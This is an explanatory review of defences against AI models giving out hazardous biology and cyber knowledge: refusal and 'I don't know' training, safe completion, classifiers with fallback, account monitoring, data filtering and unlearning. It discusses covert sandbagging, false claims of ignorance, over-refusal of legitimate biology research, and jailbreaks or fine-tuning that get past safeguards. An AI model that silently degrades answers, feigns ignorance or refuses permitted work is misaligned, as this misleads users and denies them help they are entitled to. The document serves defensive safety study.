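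The change made the restrictions visible but left them in place, which gave some critics only part of what they wanted. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, had argued that everyone except the leading laboratory should be free to use the top model for frontier work, a later Fortune (2026) article reported. Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions.

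Two details in the revised card strengthen the case for openness. Anthropic says it prioritized coverage over precision in Fable 5's classifiers to launch sooner. Such a system will catch some innocent requests, and under the hidden version the users who made them would have received worse work with no way of finding out. Anthropic also says that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase that distress.

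Visible limits are also easier to evaluate. On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, scored 88.0%. Switching to Opus 4.8 after a refusal leaves a record, so Anthropic could report that this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. If Fable 5 had silently given worse answers instead, an outside tester would have seen only a slightly weaker model.

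It is debatable whether the first version broke the constitution. The constitution's passage on sandbagging covers what Claude chooses to do, and here the company was altering Claude from outside. But the user is in the same position either way, and that argument could excuse "I don't know" training, which also produces a false statement by changing the model.

### How much the two kinds of refusal share

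Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that the mechanisms behind models' claims of ignorance and safety refusals overlap a good deal, so a developer who trains one may also change the other.

Researchers built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question is unanswerable because it concerns something invented or unverifiable, and another is answerable but inappropriate, such as a request for a real person's private phone number. The other two are harmless versions of the first two. They recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B just before each reply, in both the original models and versions trained to make both kinds of refusal. They then subtracted the activations for each harmless question from those for its counterpart, which gave one direction for "I can't know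 this" and another for "I shouldn't say this".

At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a shared line. That sounds like further evidence, but it follows from the first figure by geometry. For two directions with cosine similarity *c*, the shared part is

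√((1 + *c*)/2)

which gives 0.92 for *c* = 0.70 and 0.95 for *c* = 0.79. The part left over is between 0.32 and 0.39, so the overlap is large but incomplete.

The overlap is also asymmetric. A simple classifier trained to separate inappropriate questions from their harmless versions could separate unanswerable questions from their answerable versions with 81% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the unanswerable questions and tested on the inappropriate ones reached only 58% to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The signals that distinguish the two reasons for declining emerged mainly in the last few layers. Son and colleagues therefore describe a process in which the model first commits to declining and then selects the reason.

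Pushing the activations along either direction made the models decline more harmless questions, strongly in Llama and less so in Gemma. This is some evidence that the directions affect behaviour rather than merely correlate with it. But none of the questions involved a model feigning ignorance, so the study doesn't show whether a false "I don't know" resembles real ignorance or a safety refusal inside the model, which would be useful for evaluators to know.

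#### Why the order of training mattered

Son and colleagues trained each model in two stages so that it could do both. One stage taught it to admit ignorance, and the other used the FalseReject method to teach it to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless look-alikes. Each cell below gives the MMLU score, then the share of harmless look-alike questions refused, both in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
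|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 / 26.4 | 69.0 / 35.3 | 71.2 / 82.8 |
| Ignorance only | 65.5 / 59.6 | 70.8 / 54.8 | 65.2 / 68.6 |
| Safety only | 57.4 / 12.4 | 67.5 / 20.4 | 56.7 / 79.6 |
| Ignorance, then safety | 61.8 / 15.2 | 70.5 / 18.2 | 69.6 / 32.4 |
| Safety, then ignorance | 46.6 / 74.8 | 61.5 / 65.8 | 60.3 / 84.2 |
| Both mixed together | 55.4 / 16.0 | 64.3 / 22.4 | 62.5 / 35.8 |

All three models stayed within two points of their original MMLU scores when safety training came last, but lost between 7 and 16 points when it came first. Son and colleagues suggest that starting with safety training suppresses replies in general, before training on ignorance can make the refusals selective.

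Their explanation is plausible, but the over-refusal figures also suggest a simpler one. On Llama and Qwen, each two-stage model behaves much like a model given only its last stage of training. Ignorance training made both models refuse more than half of the harmless look-alikes, whether it was used alone or second. Safety training included examples of such questions with proper answers, so putting it last corrected the over-refusal. This doesn't explain the MMLU scores, because on Llama and Qwen, putting ignorance training last produced lower scores than either stage alone.

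Refusal probably accounts for some of the lost ability. On TriviaQA, a quiz of short factual questions, the Llama model whose safety training came first declined 49.5% of questions, up from 17.2% before any training, and its share of correct answers fell from 63.1% to 42.2%. Safety training alone also raised Llama's refusals on the quiz by 15 points, while correct answers fell by nearly 15 points and wrong answers hardly changed, so training meant for unsafe requests had made the model decline general-knowledge questions it could have answered.

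The paper's results call for caution because it gives only one per recipe, with no spread between repeated runs, and Lee and colleagues found wide variation between seeds. It also reports that the original Llama refused 21% of requests on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, whereas the earlier probe of unlearned models found 98%. The prompts or the grading must have differed. Even so, the order of training had the same effect on MMLU in all three models, so a developer who needs both behaviours might reasonably start by teaching the model to admit ignorance.

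### Ignorance that depends on an instruction

A claim of ignorance can also depend on the prompt that accompanied it in training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to stop making up answers. For short questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" 0.1. A model that is right with probability *p* earns an average of *p* points by answering, so declining scores higher only when *p* is below 10%. The main training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one set of unanswerable questions from 53.9% to over 93%.

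In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer, and the other half did not. The researchers then tested the model without this instruction in any prompt, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

This failure is surprising because the model had seen plenty of training prompts without the instruction. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only responses the model produces. If it never said "I don't know" without being told to, it never earned the 0.1 points. Supervised "I don't know" training avoids this problem by supplying the phrase as the target. For that reason, and because hazardous questions have answers, the result may not carry over to them.

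Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer adds before the user's messages. This is a sensible way to reduce made-up answers, but it is weak protection for hazardous knowledge, because anyone who runs the model without the developer's prompt also removes the instruction. A developer should test the model without the system prompt before relying on its "I don't know" answers.

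### Answering part of the question

On many hazardous subjects, a model can give a partial answer instead of refusing or answering in full. It can explain in general terms how a vaccine works, or why a kind of software flaw is serious, without giving operational detail. OpenAI calls this safe completion, and the 2025 Model Spec lists it alongside refusal as a response to harmful instructions.

OpenAI described the training method in August 2025 and used it for GPT-5. Earlier refusal training had taught models to judge the request and then either comply or decline. The newer method judges the reply instead. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how helpful the reply is and another how well it keeps to the safety policy, and the reward is the product of the two:

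reward = helpfulness × safety

These invented scores show how the product works.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, with the hazardous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation that leaves the detail out | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The same explanation with one detail too many | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If the method added the scores, the full answer would earn 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, almost the same. Because it multiplies them, a reply with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless reply earns little. OpenAI reported that the approach made GPT-5 safer and more helpful than refusal training did, with the clearest safety gains on questions that have both harmless and harmful uses.

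The product has no separate term for honesty. A false "I don't know" is as safe as a bare refusal and about as unhelpful, so it would earn roughly the same 0.1 unless a grader marked it down for being untrue. A general explanation presented as a complete answer could earn 0.6, and the user would be in the position of Fable 5's first customers. A developer can fix this by having the graders require the reply to disclose that something was left out.

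Partial answers suit questions that call for an explanation, and models already tend to give them, as Jordan's rewritten requests showed. Short factual questions leave much less room for a partial answer. Asked who wrote "If", a model might say only that the author won the Nobel Prize in Literature. If the options are Hardy, Kipling, Tennyson and Yeats, that hint rules out two of them and raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. Most WMDP questions also have a single fact as the answer, so an open refusal is usually the better choice for them.

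## Deciding what else a deployed system needs

A trained refusal is usually enough for an ordinary user. Persistent users and people who hold the weights call for other defences.

The available defences depend on where the model runs. A company that serves a model over the internet can check every message, block it or close the sender's account. Once people can download a model, its only protection is whatever the developer built into the weights.

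### Classifiers and a weaker model

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for help with a protected task, or when the main model produces something harmful. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. In the Kipling example, a classifier would flag the question about "If", and the system would pass it to a model that knows less about poetry.

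A jailbreak then has to get past two systems:

P(hazardous answer) = P(model answers) × P(classifier misses it, given that the model answers)

Suppose a jailbreak gets past the model's refusal training 10% of the time. If the classifier misses 5% of those cases, the user gets an answer 0.5% of the time. But if the disguises that get past the model also tend to get past the classifier, the classifier might miss half of those cases, and the user would get an answer 5% of the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

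Classifiers can also monitor the model's activations while it writes. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 pauses its output when the activations suggest harmful content is coming, and a separate check determines whether it continues. Another monitor covers every conversation, using a fast classifier to flag biology and cybersecurity content and a slower reasoning model to review it.

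A hosted service can also make repeated attempts costly. OpenAI worries less about a single bad reply than about a long series of them, because it expects that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help. Suppose a person needs ten hazardous answers, each attempt works 10% of the time, and each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that the company closes the account. The chance of getting any one answer before losing the account is

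0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

and the chance of getting all ten is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2%. If the company never closed accounts, the same person would get all ten after about 100 attempts on average. These numbers are invented, and a banned user can try to open another account, but they show why monitoring can matter more than a small improvement in the refusal rate.

Companies do act on what they see. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases, all blocked by Anthropic, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Gounder points out that Anthropic blocked them voluntarily.

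### Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic says it chose to do this because it judged that the model could give a malicious user significant help, and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic also rerouted certain requests about cybersecurity, chemistry and model distillation.

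The classifiers soon affected outside testing. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.2% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered more than a third of the questions, so users lost very little accuracy with the fallback on this test. The loss was larger on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with a pass rate of 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, though the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

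The GPQA result also shows that fallback is only as safe as the model that takes over. By August that model was Opus 5. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 reports that Opus 5 scored 0.55 on a multiple-choice virology test with images, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 0.59. Experts average 0.22. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5. If Opus 5 is much less useful to an attacker, as Anthropic says, the difference must lie in something this test doesn't measure, such as long practical tasks. Fallback also relies on Opus 5's own safeguards.

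#### The August revision

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

To be safe, the original classifier also blocked many requests that were very probably harmless but resembled hazardous ones. The new one blocks fewer of these. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results, symptoms or school biology, and doctors should get more help with clinical work.

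Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The difficulty is partly that legitimate work in these fields can involve dangerous materials. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a blood-pressure drug, isolated toxic components of snake venom. A classifier given only the request may be unable to tell such work from an attack. Anthropic therefore also checks the person, through a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards.

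The 85% figure measures convenience. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement doesn't say how much it misses, so an outsider can't tell whether the classifier separates the two kinds of request better or is partly just more lenient.

#### The biologists' complaint

Some biologists were still unhappy in September, though the best-documented complaint concerns another model, Claude Opus 5.5. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research how a soap-like chemical breaks open human cells in patient samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, an expert in the subject, gave the two best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%.

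One person graded this one question, so the result can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses harmless work. It does show a drawback that may be missing from a company's own figures. A refused scientist can take the question to an open model for a few cents, and so can anyone with worse intentions if the open model is good enough. The classifier then protects only against what the closed model can do that the open one can't.

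### What the trained refusals contribute

OpenAI reports how GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles biology prompts without the company's monitors. The prompts came from held-out synthetic data, attempts to break the model, and real use.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe prompts handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use prompts handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
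| Harmless prompts not over-refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Unsafe replies to severe prompts fell from 5.7% with Sol to 0.2% with Astra, while over-refusal doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. That is a good trade-off, and much better than refusal training achieved in the small-model experiments on hazardous biology. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter setting that the company can switch on for users it considers high-risk, whereas most of the small-model experiments trained models to apply the same boundary to every user.

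Trained refusals work less well against people who are trying to defeat them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Someone who tried ten of those prompts at random would still have about a 59% chance of at least one working. The comparison with Sol needs care if these prompts resemble the fixed jailbreak set in the system card, because attacker models wrote that set to beat earlier OpenAI models. Half of the prompts in that set came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes Astra's high scores there more convincing.

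Anthropic's September card covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights and therefore the same trained refusals. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone and limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, so the extra protection in biology comes from outside the weights. Besides refusals, the card lists real-time classifiers, control over who is exempt from them, a reward programme for people who report jailbreaks, rapid response to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

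The trained refusals still have some effect, since they lowered scores on several of Anthropic's biological risk tests. But Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. On Anthropic's website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled such requests.

Outside evaluators sometimes need a system's other defences switched off. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI disabled its biology filters, and the testers found the model highly capable on all their biology benchmarks. With the filters on, they would have learned more about the product but less about what an attacker could gain by bypassing the filters.

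### Why refusals do little for open weights

None of these outer layers protects a model that users can download. They can run it without a classifier and retry a question as often as they like, with no account for the provider to close. They can also fine-tune the model to stop it refusing. Refusal training usually leaves the knowledge in place, so this takes far less data than teaching the model biology, as the recovery tests by Łucki and colleagues suggest.

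A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers is in a better position, because customers who train away the model's refusals still have to send their questions through the company's classifiers. The company can also fix its mistakes, as Anthropic did when it replaced Fable 5's biology classifier two months after launch. Nobody can update the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

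Refusals are still worth having in an open model, since most people who run it will never try to remove them. To defend against those who do, the developer has to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights or remove it before release.

### Keeping the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by existing post-training methods. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

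The result makes sense because the attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject. An attack on this scale also uses far more training than most tests of unlearning, which retrain the model only briefly.

Filtering leaves a gap, because the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for, and much less against those who already have the right documents and want help understanding them. This gap probably matters more for models that reason better than a 6.9-billion-parameter one.

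Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive part of development. The developer may not find out until training has finished that the filter was too loose and left the hazardous knowledge in, or was too strict and damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Tests on smaller models help only partly, because a larger model may work out facts that a smaller one can't.

### Does unlearning remove anything?

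A developer with a finished model can't go back and filter its training data, so unlearning would be very useful if it worked. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test of whether unlearning removes information from the weights. They chose facts so that knowing some wouldn't help anyone guess the others, applied unlearning to all of them, fine-tuned the model on some, and measured its accuracy on the rest.

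Suppose a developer applies unlearning to a model's knowledge of who wrote 100 poems, and an attacker then retrains the model on the answers for 80 of them, including "Ozymandias" but not "If". Learning that Shelley wrote "Ozymandias" gives no clue about who wrote "If", so if the model can now name Kipling, the answer must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

After this retraining, none of the methods Deeb and Roger tried came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts that the model had learned in pretraining. Roger concluded that current unlearning is much closer to refusal training than to removing information. On this view, methods such as RMU differ from refusal training mainly in what the model outputs instead of the answer.

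One critic replied that the test may be too strict. Even if unlearning removed everything about Harry Potter, the model's other knowledge might constrain what is missing so closely that a little retraining would bring back the rest. Roger answered that if the knowledge is so easy to restore, we can't be confident that a malicious user couldn't restore it too. This seems right for open-weight models, because an attacker can retrain them just as the test does. It is less decisive for a hosted model, where the attacker can only send prompts and unlearning may still make jailbreaks harder.

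One of the experiment's four datasets paired random names with random birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. An early version listed some names more than once with different birthdays. After the researchers fixed this, they could no longer recover the birthdays, so unlearning did seem to have removed them. Roger took this as a warning about tests such as TOFU, the invented-authors task, which also use facts added by fine-tuning and may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. Another reader suggested that random birthdays are easy to remove because the model memorises each one in isolation. Roger found this plausible, but pointed out that facts about exact years seemed about as isolated and were easy to recover.

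The test can also miss hidden knowledge, because it relies on fine-tuning to bring out whatever the model has learned. If a developer hid the answers behind a secret marker, as Token Inoculation does, and made the model resistant to fine-tuning, the model could pass with its knowledge intact.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

If unlearning changes a model's behaviour but leaves the knowledge in its weights, a developer could copy only the behaviour into a new model. In a 2025 method called unlearn-and-distil, the developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a model with random initial weights to reproduce the unlearned model's predictions on a large body of text. The new model has none of the old weights, and the predictions it copies contain little of the hazardous knowledge.

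The order of the steps matters. The researchers also tried skipping the unlearning and instead removing the unwanted material from the distillation text. In one setting, the fresh model learned the unwanted behaviour anyway, because the original model's predictions on harmless text revealed it. Suppose a company has a secret data centre in one city and a public one in another. Given the text "The company's data centre is in", the original model assigns both cities a high probability, and the fresh model learns both, even if only the public one appears in the text.

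The main drawback is the amount of computing required. Full distillation took about as much as training a new model on filtered data. A variant called UNDO, which adds noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation, uses less. It achieved half the robustness of data filtering with about 30% of the computing used to train from scratch. Roger called these results underwhelming. The researchers replied that no such middle option had existed before, and that their attack was severe. They tried nine learning rates and kept the most successful, and the attack brought even a model that had never learned arithmetic up to 50% on it.

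They also argued that unlearning needs far fewer labels than filtering, less than 0.01% of the pretraining text in their language experiment. Roger objected that a developer could train a classifier on the same few labels and use it to filter the rest. The two approaches may then be nearly equivalent, at least for RMU, which already works much like a filter for harmful text. Neither side had run the experiment that would settle this.

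### Erasure designed to resist retraining

A September 2026 method aims to make unlearning deeper. In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary unlearning leaves the weights that produce the hazardous answer unchanged and uses other weights to suppress it, so a little retraining disrupts the suppression.

Their method, FDCU, estimates whether each weight θ currently helps to produce a hazardous answer *y*:

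A = θ × (gradient of log p(*y* | *x*) with respect to θ)

A positive value means that the weight promotes the answer. If A is zero or negative, the method shrinks any change to that weight, so the training can't easily turn it into a suppressor. Another factor protects weights that matter for ordinary text:

change = 1/(1 + α*f*) × 1/(1 + β*h*) × the ordinary unlearning update

Here *f* measures how sensitive general ability is to the weight, and *h* is 1 if A is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. The researchers set β = 20, so a weight that doesn't promote the answer receives 1/21 of the ordinary update. This makes new suppressors much harder to create, although the paper describes it as prohibiting them.

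To test it, they retrained each unlearned model on a random 20% of the forget set. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ELM and CIR are earlier unlearning methods.

| | Hazardous biology, before and after retraining | Hazardous cybersecurity, before and after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed training | 37.6% → 52.4% | 35.4% → 59.6% | 59.3% |
| ELM | 32.2% → 41.2% | 27.2% → 38.5% | 61.6% |
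| CIR | 32.4% → 33.4% | 27.9% → 27.1% | 62.5% |
| FDCU | 31.9% → 32.5% | 27.3% → 27.4% | 62.8% |

FDCU's results barely change after retraining, but neither do CIR's, and the differences between the two are within sampling error. FDCU borrows CIR's loss for this task, which probably accounts for most of its robustness. The new constraint has clearer support from a separate experiment on harmful requests. Without the constraint, a small Qwen model's refusal rate after retraining was 81.2% instead of 88.6%.

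The retraining was also light. It used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, with one learning rate and three passes through the data. Earlier methods that were said to resist fine-tuning failed when attackers switched to LoRA or chose a better learning rate, so surviving one setting is weak evidence of resistance. If FDCU and CIR held up against a determined attacker, they would be counterexamples to Roger's conclusion. For now, a developer about to release open weights has better evidence for filtering the pretraining data than for using either method.

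| Defence | Protects against | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Ordinary users and some jailbreaks | Over-refusal | Astra handled 99.8% of severe biology prompts safely, but 8.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks worked |
| Classifiers with fallback | Persistent users of a hosted model | Legitimate research blocked or sent to a weaker model | Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology at launch; fallbacks later fell by about 85%, with no miss rate in the announcement |
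| Monitoring, bans and verified access | Long projects and repeated attempts on a hosted model | Less privacy, and identity checks for specialists | Anthropic blocked five cases; little public data on what such checks miss |
| Filtering pretraining data | Holders of the weights who lack the source material | An early decision that is expensive to change | Resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning at 6.9 billion parameters, but not information in the prompt |
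| Unlearning after training | Direct questions and, with newer methods, light retraining | Some loss of general ability | Older methods failed Deeb and Roger's test; FDCU stayed at 32.5% on biology after light retraining |
| Unlearn-and-distil | Heavier retraining | About 30% of full training for half the robustness of filtering | Tests on arithmetic and language skills |
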